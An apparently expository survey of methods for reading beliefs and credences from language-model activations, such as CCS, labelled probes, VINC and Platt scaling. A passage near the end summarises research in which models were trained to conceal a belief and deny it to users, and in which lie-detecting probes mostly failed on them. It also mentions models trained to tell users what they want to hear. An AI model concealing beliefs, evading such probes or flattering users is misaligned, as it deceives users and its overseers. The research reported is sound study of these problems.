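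The simplest scheme pays two people when their answers match. *Information Elicitation Sans Verification* (Waggoner and Chen, 2013) shows that this scheme elicits the answer that is correct according to the players' common knowledge. A player who knows that a popular belief is false would lose money by saying so. A probe trained only to agree with other probes would have a similar problem, since agreeing on a popular misconception would not increase its loss.

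### Whether one model can supply independent views

To use any of these methods on a language model, a researcher needs at least three sources of information about each statement, and the sources' errors must be independent. She could train probes at three layers, put the statement into three prompts, or write three paraphrases of it.

Using different layers, prompts or paraphrases in place of labels is unlikely to work if the aim is truth. Each layer computes its activations from those of the layer before, so an error in an early layer can easily persist in later ones. The model processes every prompt and paraphrase with the same weights, which it learned from its training data. If those data repeat a misconception, the model will probably make the same mistake however the researcher phrases the statement.

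Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes with labels on plain sentences at three layers of LLaMA 30b, then tested them on negated scientific facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The probes had been right 81% to 83% of the time on plain scientific facts, but on the negated ones their accuracies were 40.8%, 37.3% and 37.3%. All three were below chance, so the assumption that they were better than chance would have been false even if their errors on individual sentences had been independent. A researcher who relied on that assumption would have mistaken each probe's error rate for its accuracy, and estimated accuracies of about 59%, 63% and 63%.

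Independence fails more clearly for their CCS probes. The probes at the last layer and the fourth from last both detected the word "not", and their average outputs imply that they classified at least 90% of the sentences the same way. If their errors had been independent, probes with such low accuracies would have agreed on only about 51%.

Suppose a researcher had three such probes, all of which detected "not" perfectly, and a dataset in which 60% of the sentences didn't contain "not". All three probes would call exactly those sentences "true", so the share called "true" by one probe, by any two, and by all three would be 60%. The equations of Liu and colleagues would then give error rates of zero and a 60% share of true statements. Their scheme detects forecasters who all give the same answer to every question, and pays them nothing, but it can't detect forecasters who have all answered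 the same wrong question, such as whether a sentence contains "not" instead of whether it is true.

With three views, the researcher can't test whether the views are independent, because she has as many unknowns as data points. Three true-or-false verdicts can form eight patterns, and since the pattern frequencies sum to 1, only seven of them can vary freely. She has to use those seven to estimate the share of true statements and two error rates for each view, which makes seven unknowns. A fourth view would give her fifteen free frequencies and only nine unknowns, so a poor fit would show that the views weren't independent. But a good fit would show only that some property with two values explains the agreement, and that property could be whether a statement contains the word "not", if all four views detected it perfectly.

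### Belief as the shared property

When the goal is to find a model's beliefs rather than the truth, it might help that views from the same model share its errors. Suppose a model has all-or-nothing beliefs, 80% of which are true, and a researcher reads each belief through three paraphrases. Each reading matches the belief 90% of the time, and the mismatches are independent. The readings are then true 74% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1). But each pair of readings agrees 82% of the time, so the method from the three-classifier example would estimate their accuracy at 90%. This overestimates how often the readings are true but correctly estimates how often they match the model's beliefs.

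If this worked, a researcher could find out what a model believes without any labels, and the result would be about the model rather than the world, but it wouldn't give her the model's credences. Suppose she used the three readings to train a probe with the corrected Brier score. The model's belief would take the place of the outcome, so an output of 0.7 would mean that the model believes 70% of the statements with similar activations, not that it believes any of them to degree 0.7. An ideal probe would output 1 for every statement the model believes, however weakly.

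Graded credences would also undermine the assumption of independence, because readings would presumably agree more often on statements the model is sure of than on those it is unsure of. Suppose three readings are each right 95% of the time on half of the statements and 60% of the time on the other half, with independent errors within each half. Their overall accuracy is 77.5%, but the method would estimate about 83%, because all three tend to be right on the easy statements and to make their mistakes on the hard ones. The differences in confidence that credences are supposed to record would therefore make the estimate too high.

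Steinhardt and Liang partly address this kind of problem by dividing a class into subclasses. If there are several ways of writing a 4, for example, the views may be independent only within each way of writing it, so each way becomes a subclass. This requires the views to contain enough information to tell the subclasses apart. A researcher might likewise divide statements into groups by how sure the model is. The method could then recover the size of each group and how the views behave within it, but not that one group has a credence of 0.6 and another 0.9. To assign those credences, she would need a further assumption, such as that the model's credence equals the share of its readings that come out "true".

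Independent errors would be somewhat more plausible if the views were different language models that had learned from different text. But the property they shared would then be the truth or a common belief, not any one model's credence.

The second step of Levinstein and Herrmann's argument is therefore false if it means that each statement needs a label, but close to true if it means that training with a strictly proper rule needs some information about the truth from outside the data. A researcher can replace the labels with known error rates, with a seed model, or with independent errors and one bit about which answer is more common. Each option relies on an assumption that restricts what the truth could be, as the labels did. If that assumption is false, she may get a confident estimate of the wrong thing with no sign of the error.

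These methods estimate the loss a probe would have if labels were available, so at best they produce the same probe that training with labels would. For an overconfident model like the invented one in the first section, that probe's outputs can match how often statements are true instead of the model's credences.

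## What does a probe measure once it is scored against labels?

A researcher who has ground-truth labels can train a probe with the Brier score or the logarithmic score, both of which are strictly proper. With enough data and a flexible enough probe, the outputs approach the probability that a statement is true given its activation. This probability depends on the language model, the world and the choice of statements, and it can differ from the model's credence.

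### A credence of 0.9 and an output of 0.6

Suppose a language model has a credence of 0.9 in each of 1,000 statements, but only 600 of them are true. If the probe can't tell them apart, it has to give them all the same output p. Its average Brier penalty is then

0.6(1 − p)² + 0.4p² = 0.24 + (p − 0.6)².

The best output is 0.6, with a penalty of 0.24. An output of 0.9 would match the model's credence but has a penalty of 0.33.

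The algebra is the same as for an honest forecaster, except that the share of true statements replaces her credence. Training adjusts the probe after the labels are known, so the actual outcomes determine the result, and the formula doesn't include the model's credence of 0.9.

A real dataset contains many different activations, and the total penalty is a sum over groups of statements that share an activation. If a probe can give each group its own output, it minimises the penalty by outputting the fraction of that group's statements that are true. These fractions approach the underlying probabilities as the dataset grows. This takes a lot of data, because real activations contain thousands of numbers and hardly any two are identical. With too few statements, a flexible probe can memorise the labels and output nearly 1 or 0 for every training statement, so it looks as confident as a CCS probe.

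Most probes are linear and can't give every group its own output. But if a linear probe is trained with the logarithmic score and training can adjust its offset freely, its average output over the training statements ends up equal to the share of them that are true. If the average were any higher, lowering the offset slightly would reduce the loss. The invented model from the first section has an average credence of 0.75 in 200 statements, of which 55% are true. A linear probe trained this way on those statements and their labels will output 0.55 on average, whatever the activations contain, so it can't match all the credences.

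This can happen even if the probe reads the right part of the activation. Suppose the invented model stores the log odds of its credence as a single number, which is 2.20 for the geography statements (credence 0.9) and 0.41 for the medical ones (credence 0.6). A probe with a weight of 1 on that number and no offset would report the credences. Training with labels instead gives a weight of about 0.70 and an offset of about −0.69, so the probe reports how often the statements are true, which is 0.7 for geography and 0.4 for medicine.

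More informative activations can widen the gap between a probe's output and the model's credence. Suppose the activations for the 1,000 statements also encode whether each statement came from a reference work or a forum. 90% of the 500 statements from reference works are true, but only 30% of the 500 from forums are. If the model ignores the source and has a credence of 0.9 in every statement, a probe that uses the source will output 0.9 for the reference works and 0.3 for the forums.

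The researcher's choice of statements also affects the probe's output. If she discarded half of the 400 false statements, 75% of the remainder would be true and the original probe would output 0.75 instead of 0.6, even though the model would still have a credence of 0.9 in each remaining statement.

A probe trained with labels reports credences if the model is calibrated on the training statements and its activations contain no information about their truth beyond the credence. But researchers often want to know whether a model is overconfident, and they can't use this method to find out because it assumes the model is calibrated.

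For the same reason, the well-calibrated probes of Sarfati and colleagues don't show that the models had well-calibrated credences that they didn't state. Training a probe towards the frequency of correct answers would produce well-calibrated outputs even if the models' own credences were poorly calibrated.

### The uncle's stock tips

Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate the problem with an analogy. Someone earns money by forecasting stock prices and relies entirely on advice from her uncle, who is systematically wrong. When he predicts that a price will rise, she forecasts a fall. Her forecasts are accurate, but they are the opposite of what he thinks.

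A labelled probe could do the same. If a model marked a class of statements as true and most of them were false, training on the labels would lead the probe to give low outputs to statements that the model believes. The example of 0.9 and 0.6 is a milder case, like an uncle who is right 60% of the time when he says he is "90% sure". His niece would be wise to treat his 90% as 60%, but anyone who wanted to know how sure he was would need the original 90%.

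A probe trained with labels may also fail to match the frequency of truth on statements that differ from its training data. Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes trained on labelled statements did worse than chance on negated scientific facts. They then trained new probes on a dataset that included the plain version of every test sentence and 550 labelled negations about companies, but accuracy on the negated facts was still only 53% to 60%, depending on the layer. They think the original probes had probably learned a feature that coincides with truth in the training sentences but not elsewhere, such as being true and containing no negation.

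The labels can also be wrong or debatable. Levinstein and Herrmann noticed that Azaria and Mitchell's scientific facts include the debatable claim that humans have five senses. A probe learns to predict the label, so if the labels follow the textbooks, its outputs will approach the probability that the textbooks endorse a statement.

### Scoring a probe against the model's own answers

A scoring rule needs an outcome, but that outcome can be something other than the statement's truth. A researcher could ask the model a yes-or-no question, sample an answer from its output probabilities, and record 1 for "Yes" and 0 for "No". She could then train a probe with the Brier score to predict these answers from the activations. This requires no ground-truth labels, so the argument that a strictly proper rule needs them doesn't apply.

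By the same algebra, the probe's output now approaches the share of "Yes" answers among questions with the same activation. If the model says "Yes" 90% of the time to each of the 1,000 statements, the probe will output 0.9, which is the model's credence in this example. A probe scored against the labels would output 0.6 instead, because only 60% of the statements are true.

However, how often a model gives an answer depends on settings that the user chooses, such as the temperature, T. The model computes a logit for each possible token and divides it by T before converting the logits to probabilities. For two options, this raises the odds to the power 1/T. Odds of 9 to 1 at a temperature of 1 become 81 to 1 at a temperature of 0.5, which is a probability of about 0.99.

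| Temperature | Share of "Yes" if it is 0.90 at T = 1 | Share of "Yes" if it is 0.60 at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| 0.25 | 0.9998 | 0.84 |

A probe trained on answers sampled at a temperature of 0.5 would report 0.99, and one trained on answers sampled at 2 would report 0.75, even though the model's weights are the same. Keeling and Street argue that a model's credences, if it has any, must be encoded in its weights, so a number that changes with the temperature a user sets is not a reliable measure of them.

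Users can also change the frequencies by restricting which tokens the model may produce. Top-p sampling keeps only the most probable tokens, adding them in order until their combined probability passes a threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, an answer with a probability of 0.9 is the only one left, so the model gives it every time. An answer with a probability of 0.6 doesn't reach the threshold alone, so the model can still give the other answer.

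Keeling and Street accept that there may be a non-arbitrary choice of sampling settings. Developers usually train models at a temperature of 1, so a researcher can sample at that temperature without excluding any tokens. This removes the distortion, but Keeling and Street see no positive reason to think that the resulting frequencies reflect the model's credences.

There are some reasons to doubt that the frequency with which a model says "Yes" matches its credence. A person who is 60% sure that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*, and who wants to be right as often as possible, will say "Yes" every time someone asks, so her frequency will be 1 while her credence is 0.6. A model trained to predict text could instead say "Yes" as often as the writers of its training data would, even if its own credence is different. Many models have also had further training based on users' ratings, which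 Herrmann and Levinstein say makes them better at telling users what they want to hear. In those models, even at a temperature of 1, a frequency of 0.9 may partly reflect which answers people liked.

The researcher also has to decide what counts as an answer. Keeling and Street consider several rules for getting a credence from a model's output probabilities. The simplest uses the probability of the token "Yes", but the model could also output "sure" or "absolutely". Adding up all the affirmative tokens includes these, but the totals for "Yes" and "No" still don't sum to 1, because the model gives some probability to irrelevant tokens such as "triangle" and "Basingstoke". Dividing each total by the sum of the two makes them sum to 1 but leaves out "probably" and "unsure", which are relevant. If "Yes" has a probability of 70% and "probably" has 12%, there is no obvious way to combine them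 into one number.

A researcher can avoid this difficulty by allowing only two answers, but the wording of the question still matters. "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?" mean the same thing, but a model can give them different probabilities. A probe trained on one version would learn the frequencies for that version.

The most serious problem is that if a model denies something it believes, a probe that predicts its answers perfectly will report the denial rather than the belief.

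### Predicting how much the answers vary

Semantic entropy is a measure of a model's uncertainty. A researcher samples several answers to a question, groups those with the same meaning, and calculates the entropy of the groups. If a model names David Fincher 40 times out of 100, Sofia Coppola 35 times and Quentin Tarantino 25 times, the entropy is 1.08, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three groups. If it names Fincher 95 times and one other director 5 times, the entropy is 0.20.

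Sampling many answers to each new question is slow, so in 2024 Kossen and colleagues trained probes to predict semantic entropy from a model's activations. The training uses the model's own answers, without labels for which ones are correct. The probes predict how widely the answers spread, but not which answer the model favours. On a yes-or-no question, the entropy is the same whether the model answers "Yes" 90% of the time or 10% of the time.

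*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that semantic entropy, measured directly, is a poor guide to whether an answer is correct. Its AUROC was 0.55, where 0.5 is chance, because models produce misconceptions with high confidence. Methods based on outputs scored between 0.44 and 0.64, while probes on the activations scored between 0.80 and 0.97. A probe that predicted semantic entropy perfectly would detect errors just as poorly as semantic entropy does.

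But this weakness doesn't count against semantic entropy as a measure of confidence. If a model is sure of a misconception, a good measure of its confidence should be high when the model asserts that misconception. A measure that flagged the misconception would be better at detecting errors but less accurate about what the model believes.

*The Confidence Manifold* interprets the gap as a sign that the models contain information about correctness that their outputs don't express. The uncle analogy suggests another explanation: the activations differ between right and wrong answers, but the model doesn't use the difference, just as the uncle never acted on the accurate forecasts in his advice. Choosing between these explanations requires changing the activations and seeing what happens to the answers. *The Confidence Manifold* reports such a test on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Shifting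 the activations along the learned direction changed the error rate by 10.9 percentage points, while shifting them along random and orthogonal directions had no effect. The model's answers therefore depend on something along the learned direction, but this doesn't show that positions along it are degrees of belief.

### What a belief needs besides accuracy

Levinstein and Herrmann explain the uncle case using three conditions that Harding proposed in 2023 for a pattern of activations to represent a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the model must use the pattern to perform its task, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property. The niece's forecasts carry plenty of information about stock prices, but her uncle doesn't use them. He buys stocks based on his own forecasts, so those are his beliefs.

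In their later paper, Herrmann and Levinstein propose their own four criteria: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can satisfy each to a different degree, and the better it satisfies them, the more useful it is to call it a belief. They consider Harding's criterion that misrepresentation be possible redundant, because anything that represents truth can assign the wrong truth-value to a statement.

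**Accuracy** applies to statements that the model should be in a position to know. If the model has all-or-nothing beliefs about these statements, many of those beliefs should be true, and if it has credences, they should do well under a strictly proper scoring rule. Herrmann and Levinstein ask for accuracy because true beliefs should help explain why the model performs well. They compare this with the principle of charity in philosophy, under which an interpreter has to assume that a stranger's beliefs are largely true to make sense of the stranger at all. They considered asking only for reasonable beliefs, but reasonableness is much harder to test than truth.

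This criterion penalizes a faithful probe of an overconfident model. For the 1,000 statements in the first example, a probe that correctly reported a credence of 0.9 would have an average Brier penalty of 0.33, worse than the 0.25 it would get by answering 0.5 to everything. Restricting the test to settled facts reduces the conflict, because a capable model should have high credences in true statements, but it also leaves few of the statements on which credences and frequencies differ. In a footnote, Herrmann and Levinstein suggest adding statements that the model couldn't reasonably have a full belief about, such as whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even. That would check whether the probe's outputs are moderate where they should be, but not whether the model's credence in another statement is 0.7 or 0.9.

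**Coherence** requires credences to obey the laws of probability, at least approximately, and to stay the same when a claim is reworded. "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" should get the same output. A method that works for "Paris is in France" and for "Proust was a French author" should also work for logical combinations of them, such as the two joined by "and". Coherence alone is not enough to identify the model's credences, because a representation of common belief can also be coherent.

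**Uniformity** means that the same method of reading the representation should work for different subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. A probe needs this to be useful on questions that nobody can label. Herrmann and Levinstein call it a pragmatic requirement, since a model could track the truth in a piecemeal way that researchers can't follow. One study they cite provides some weak evidence against uniformity, because the direction of truth seemed to differ between positive and negative statements about cities.

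**Use** requires the model to rely on the representation when it produces text, as a person relies on a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate a test with a model choosing between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple on a rainy day. Suppose it picks the umbrella, and a researcher then shifts the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. If the model now chooses the newspaper, that is evidence that the representation was guiding its choice.

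Such tests are hard to design because a model's output depends on its aims as well as its beliefs. More accurate beliefs would help a model whether it was trying to tell the truth or to deceive, but its output would differ between the two cases.

Tests of use like those in the examples, which move a statement from true to false, can show that a direction matters but not what credence to assign to each position along it. Two probes can share a direction even if one reports 0.9 and the other 0.6 for the same activation, and pushing the activation along that direction would have the same effect whichever probe was used. A test of degree would need choices that depend on how likely something is. For instance, a model that takes an umbrella only if it puts the chance of rain above 70% should take one at a credence of 0.9 but not at 0.6. Even then, the researcher would have to know how the model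 weighs getting wet against carrying an umbrella unnecessarily.

### Tests on recent models

In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) applied all four criteria to language models. They trained linear probes on the residual stream, the running vector that each layer adds to, and on individual attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. They report that large models distinguish truth from falsehood well, and that steering activations along the probes' directions reliably changes what the models do. They found only moderate coherence. Training on diverse data gave directions that stayed consistent across subjects. The results were particularly encouraging for individual heads.

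Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have propositional attitudes, such as beliefs, according to some standard accounts. Their evidence is considerably better than accuracy alone, because the steering results directly address the uncle objection. But it supports the claim that models have something like beliefs more than it supports any particular credence. The models did less well on coherence, the criterion most relevant to the numerical values of credences. Mendozza and Søgaard also measured coherence partly with calibrated probes, whose outputs needn't match the model's credences.

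Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that methods which match internal representations to beliefs and desires are too fragile, and that researchers should ground their interpretations in behaviour instead. For credences, relying on behaviour would bring back the problems with temperature, wording and dishonest answers, at least if the only behaviour used were answers to questions.

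Dishonest answers are also where a probe for beliefs would be most useful, and Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested several detectors on them in *Did you lie?*. They trained 13 models to hide a belief or habit and looked for evidence of it in the models' written reasoning. One model used feminine word endings when it translated a user's sentence into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. Two of the detectors were probes trained on labelled examples of honest and dishonest answers. When prompts told ordinary models to lie, the probes' median balanced accuracy was 0.85 and 0.81. On the models trained to conceal something, it fell to 0.52 and 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. A classifier based on output probabilities fell from 0.85 to 0.50. Another language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had kept only cases where the belief was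 visible there. Both probes still had an AUROC of 0.75 on the concealing models, so they kept some ability to rank lies above honest answers, but the cut-offs the researchers had set on ordinary text no longer worked well. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes. They also caution that their own checks give only probabilistic evidence of the models' beliefs, so some of the labels may be wrong.

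### Whether there is a credence to find

All of this leaves open whether language models have credences. Keeling and Street argue that researchers who attribute credences to models usually mean it literally. If models have no credences, all such attributions are false, however well calibrated the numbers are.

Levinstein and Herrmann argue that a system trained only to predict the next token could still have beliefs. They think sceptics who deny this confuse the system's goal with its means of reaching that goal. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, not for true beliefs, but humans still track the truth in some areas because it helps. Tracking the truth might likewise help a model to predict text, but whether it does so is an empirical question.

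Keeling and Street think that credences in language models are plausible but that the evidence is inconclusive. They don't rely on what models say about their own confidence, because models learn to imitate people who talk about theirs. A better argument is that credences might be the best explanation of what models can do. For example, a model can navigate a simulated environment with commands such as "move left" and then describe the layout. It might do this by having degrees of confidence about where things are or by relying on statistical patterns in language, and nobody has shown that credences are the better explanation.

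Successful probes make it a little more plausible that models have some attitude towards statements, because they show that activations contain information about whether those statements are true. Keeling and Street point out that this attitude needn't be belief. If a model had desires about the statements, and the strength of those desires happened to correlate with truth, a probe could also predict truth better than chance. Changing the activations and observing the effects on the model's choices can help to rule this out, since beliefs and desires should affect those choices differently.

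Even a belief-like attitude might not come in degrees. A model could mark each statement as true or false without any measure of confidence. If it marked 1,000 statements as true but only 600 were, a probe trained with labels would output 0.6 for each one if it couldn't tell the true statements from the false ones. The model would have no credence for that output to match.

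## What happens when the confidence term is changed or the outputs are recalibrated?

The confidence loss in CCS keeps the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything, but it also pushes the outputs towards 0 and 1 whatever the model's credence. Some researchers have looked for a replacement that rules out the constant answer without pushing the outputs to the extremes, and others have kept the CCS probe and corrected its outputs afterwards. Most measured accuracy or AUROC rather than calibration.

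### Fixing the length of the weights

Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, replaced the CCS loss with one that doesn't use probabilities at all. Let x and y be the positions of a contrast pair's two activations along some direction, before any sigmoid. Their midpoint-displacement loss is

(λ − 1) × average of (x − y)² + λ × average of (x + y)²,

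where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that the researcher chooses. The first term is negative when λ is below 1, so a direction has a lower loss if the members of each pair lie far apart along it. The second term penalises pairs whose midpoint is far from 0. For example, positions of 3 and −3 are 6 apart with a midpoint of 0, and they have a lower loss than positions of 5 and 1, which are 4 apart with a midpoint of 3.

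Fry and colleagues also fix the length of the weight vector at 1. This rules out a probe with all its weights at zero, which in CCS outputs the same value for every text. The reward for displacement rules out directions along which the activations don't differ. The fixed length also keeps the weights from growing, so nothing pushes the outputs to the extremes. But the loss selects only a direction. The researcher still has to choose the scale, and a length of 1 has no more to do with credence than a length of 10.

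The experiments tested the loss on five datasets with activations from three models, treating UnifiedQA's encoder (which reads the question) and decoder (which writes the answer) separately. λ was chosen in two ways, once to imitate CCS as closely as possible and once, using labels, to maximise accuracy on the training data.

| Probe | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| CCS | 71.1% |
| Midpoint-displacement, λ chosen to imitate CCS | 71.8% |
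| Midpoint-displacement, λ chosen with labels | 75.6% |
| First principal component of the differences | 73.1% |
| Random directions | 63.9% |
| Labelled probe | 86.7% |

Three of the twenty combinations of activations and dataset account for about four fifths of the 4.5-percentage-point gain over CCS, and in all three, λ = 0 was selected using the labels. At that value the loss only rewards displacement, so it is the same as the principal-component method that Burns and colleagues had already tried. The new loss therefore added little beyond evidence that an older method sometimes works better than CCS.

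The values of λ that best imitate CCS are more informative. They were all between 0.90 and 0.99, so CCS behaves as if it cares much more about keeping midpoints near 0 than about displacement. Multiplying out the squares gives

(2λ − 1) × (average of x² + average of y²) + 2 × average of xy,

which penalises spread whenever λ is above one half. This is in some tension with the argument from the work on cluster normalisation that CCS favours directions along which the members of a pair lie far apart. Fry and colleagues explain the preference by the shape of the sigmoid. If a pair has logits of 8 and 5, both outputs are above 0.99 even though the logits are 3 apart, so CCS gains little from the distance unless the midpoint is near 0.

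Fry and colleagues measured accuracy and direction for the new loss, but not calibration. For CCS itself, they compared confidence with accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. The probe on UnifiedQA's encoder gave more confident outputs but was right only 52.3% of the time, while the probe on the decoder was right 97.8% of the time with outputs clustered around 0.5. So a less confident probe can be much more accurate, and CCS outputs don't always reach the extremes in 1,000 passes, presumably because the weights sometimes grow too slowly. Fry and colleagues recommend that researchers stop describing the outputs as probabilities.

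### Variance and paraphrases

In spring 2023 a team led from EleutherAI, a research group that works on open language models, built a method called VINC, for variance, invariance and negative covariance. The researcher writes several paraphrases of each statement and of its negation. VINC then finds the direction of length 1 that maximises

α(Var(x) + Var(y)) − βW − 2γCov(x, y).

In this formula, x is the average position of a statement's paraphrases, y is the average position of its negation's paraphrases, and W measures how much paraphrases of the same claim differ in position. The researcher chooses the weights α, β and γ.

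The variance term serves the same purpose as the confidence loss. A direction along which nothing varied would trivially satisfy the other two terms, but its total score would be 0, and a direction that separated the statements could score higher. The covariance term replaces the consistency loss and rewards directions along which a statement's position tends to be high when its negation's is low, without requiring the two to balance exactly. The paraphrase term is new, and it reflects a property that credences should have, since rewording a claim shouldn't change how strongly anyone believes it.

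The best direction is the leading eigenvector of a matrix, so a computer can find it directly, without the random starting weights and the decision about when to stop that arbitrarily influence CCS. The eigenvector doesn't provide a scale, because its length is again simply set to 1.

With β = 0, VINC and the midpoint-displacement loss are the same method with the constants renamed (γ = 1 and α = 1 − 2λ). The values of λ that imitate CCS would make α negative, between −0.80 and −0.98, which VINC doesn't allow. VINC was intended as an improvement on CCS, but it therefore can't reproduce the balance that CCS seems to strike.

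The method uses labels to decide which end of the direction means "true". An extended version, VINC-S, has an optional fourth term that also uses labels, rewarding distance between the average true statement and the average false one. EleutherAI tested the method on the "quirky" models that answer falsely for Bob, training probes on Alice's easy questions and testing them on Bob's hard ones. Averaged over all layers, the best settings had an AUROC of 0.648, compared with 0.63 for the labelled fourth term alone and 0.611 for the principal-component method.

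These differences are small, and the 0.648 comes from the best of many settings the team tried. EleutherAI calls the empirical side of the project "largely unsuccessful". The effects of the individual terms are discouraging for anyone looking for credences. The variance term was important, although it has no connection with the laws of probability and the team had expected it to be useless. Negation consistency, which follows from those laws, made the results worse when they were averaged over all layers. Paraphrase invariance may have helped slightly. These findings concern only ranking, because the measure was AUROC.

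### A class for uncertain statements

*Does It Know?* (2023) introduces uncertainty-detecting CCS, which uses only unlabelled data to train a probe that classifies the model's belief about a text as true, false or uncertain. With the third category, the probe no longer has to classify one text in every pair as true and the other as false.

With the extra class, a probe could again give a constant answer by calling every statement uncertain. Negation consistency can't rule this out, because anyone uncertain about a statement should also be uncertain about its negation. In practice the method avoided this. Setting aside the statements the probe called uncertain improved accuracy on the rest across a diverse set of models and tasks, so the probe must have kept some statements and selected them better than chance. Suppose a probe would classify 70 of 100 statements correctly. If it sets aside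 40, including 20 it would have got right, it is right about 50 of the remaining 60, or 83%.

Such a result shows that a probe can at least separate its more reliable answers from its less reliable ones. It doesn't show how confident the model is within either group, so the three classes resemble categorical belief more than credence.

*Does It Know?* introduces a dataset called TYMES to test the uncertain class. It contains true and falsified facts from news articles, each with a date. A researcher can use the dates to select events that happened after a model's training data ended, so the model can't have been trained on reports of them. These events are more suitable for testing credences than settled facts are, because the right answer depends on what information the model could have had. "Uncertain" won't be right for every such event, though, since a model could reasonably have a credence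 of 0.95 that a stable government survived another week.

Later multiclass probes use labels again. *Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) combines a multiclass probe with conformal prediction, which normally uses labelled examples to decide when the evidence is too weak for a single answer.

### Fitting two numbers to labelled statements

A researcher can also leave the direction alone and correct the numbers afterwards. The usual method is Platt scaling, which John Platt proposed in 1999 for support vector machines, a type of classifier whose scores aren't probabilities. Bao and colleagues used it for that purpose with one of their labelled probes. As *Probability Calibration for Knowledge Graph Embedding Models* (2019) describes it, the method fits a logistic regression to the classifier's scores. For a score z, the corrected output is

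p = σ(Az + B),

where A is a slope, B is an offset and σ is the sigmoid. The researcher chooses the A and B that give the best logarithmic score on a set of labelled statements, preferably ones that she didn't use to train the classifier.

Suppose a CCS probe gives every statement a logit of 6 or −6, which is an output of 0.998 or 0.002. The researcher labels a sample and finds that 70% of the statements with a logit of 6 are true, as are 30% of those with a logit of −6. The best fit is A = 0.14 and B = 0, which changes the outputs to 0.7 and 0.3. If the probe had been reversed, with high outputs for false statements, the fit would give A = −0.14 and correct the sign as well.

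Because the method fits only two numbers, it needs far fewer labels than training a probe with thousands of weights. A label-free method could find the direction using a large unlabelled dataset, and a small labelled dataset could then set the scale, though only roughly if it is very small. With 50 labelled statements, an observed accuracy of 70% is compatible with a true accuracy from about 57% to 83%. With 1,000, the range is about 67% to 73%. So 50 labels would be enough to show that an output of 0.998 is overconfident, but not to distinguish 0.65 from 0.75.

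More labels don't guarantee that Platt scaling will calibrate a probe. *Optimal and Provable Calibration in High-Dimensional Binary Classification* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, Platt scaling approaches a calibrated predictor as the labelled set grows. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (2025) constructs a case in which Platt scaling's output stays miscalibrated even with unlimited data. This can happen because Platt scaling fits a slope and an offset, which can only stretch and shift a sigmoid. They can't match a share of true statements that rises with the probe's logit and then levels off at 80%.

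It also matters whether the researcher fits the line to the logits or to the outputs. In a case study with a neural network, *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (2024) found a Brier score of 0.0227 when Platt scaling used logits and 0.0245, the worst of six methods, when it used probabilities. The choice probably matters for CCS, because its outputs are often very close to 0 or 1. For example, logits of 5 and 10 become outputs of 0.993 and 0.99995. If 70% of the statements with the lower output were true and 90% of those with the higher one, a line fitted to the outputs would need a slope of about 200 to match those rates, and it would then change an output of 0.9 to practically 0.

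Someone without labels might borrow a slope that worked elsewhere. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) tried this on language models' forecasts, which tend to hedge towards 0.5. It multiplied the log odds of each forecast by √3, a value from earlier work, so that a forecast of 0.7 became 0.81. The average Brier score worsened slightly, from 0.1517 to 0.1542, and the squared error in negation consistency rose by 61%. Stretching the log odds magnifies existing incoherence. For example, forecasts of 0.7 for an event and 0.4 for its negation sum to 1.10 before stretching and 1.14 after.

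*CCS-Lib* (Laurito, Belrose and colleagues, 2025) presents a software package for training and comparing probes that includes Platt scaling. Its enhanced version of CCS has a learnable slope and offset, which the developers added to deal with the sign problem rather than to produce credences. The CCS loss is the same for a probe and its reversal, so the slope can settle the sign only if it is fitted using labels or other outside information. The package uses VINC by default and can also train a probe with labels for comparison.

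Platt scaling fits A and B to ground-truth labels, which moves the probe's outputs towards how often statements are true, just as training a whole probe on labels does. If a probe already reported an overconfident model's credences correctly, Platt scaling would improve its forecasts by moving them away from what the model believes.

### A student comparison

*Calibrated Contrast-Consistent Search*, by Tao, McCann and Calero Forero, compares a modified CCS loss with Platt scaling and isotonic regression, using DeBERTa on IMDB film reviews and BoolQ. It is a student report from a Stanford course on natural language processing and lacks the checks of a published paper, but it gives Brier scores, which research on CCS often omits.

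Their modification uses dropout, which randomly switches off part of a network's input. They run the probe several times on the same activation with different parts switched off and measure the variance of its outputs. They add this variance, the dropout loss, to the CCS loss or use it in place of the confidence loss. They hoped it would make the probe less likely to give outputs near 0 or 1.

It isn't clear why it should. When the dropout loss replaces the confidence loss, a probe that outputs 0.5 for everything has a loss of 0, because its outputs are consistent and never vary. Extreme outputs also vary little. If dropout moves a logit of 6 up or down by 1, the output stays between 0.993 and 0.999, while the same change to a logit of 0.5 moves the output between 0.38 and 0.82. The loss is therefore low for both the constant answer and the extremes, and the random starting weights may determine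 which one training approaches. In the students' experiments, the outputs remained about as extreme as those of ordinary CCS. According to the report, training also didn't pass gradients through the extra runs, in which case the new term couldn't have changed the weights.

| Method | Uses labels | IMDB accuracy | IMDB Brier score | BoolQ accuracy | BoolQ Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | No | 86.1% | 0.107 | 65.8% | 0.259 |
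| Dropout loss replaces confidence loss | No | 87.5% | 0.095 | 65.7% | 0.260 |
| Ordinary dropout, no confidence loss | No | 87.4% | 0.093 | 65.4% | 0.247 |
| CCS with Platt scaling | Yes | 87.3% | 0.089 | 68.6% | 0.198 |
| CCS with isotonic regression | Yes | 72.1% | 0.155 | 66.2% | 0.225 |
| Logistic regression | Yes | 93.0% | 0.055 | 80.5% | 0.139 |

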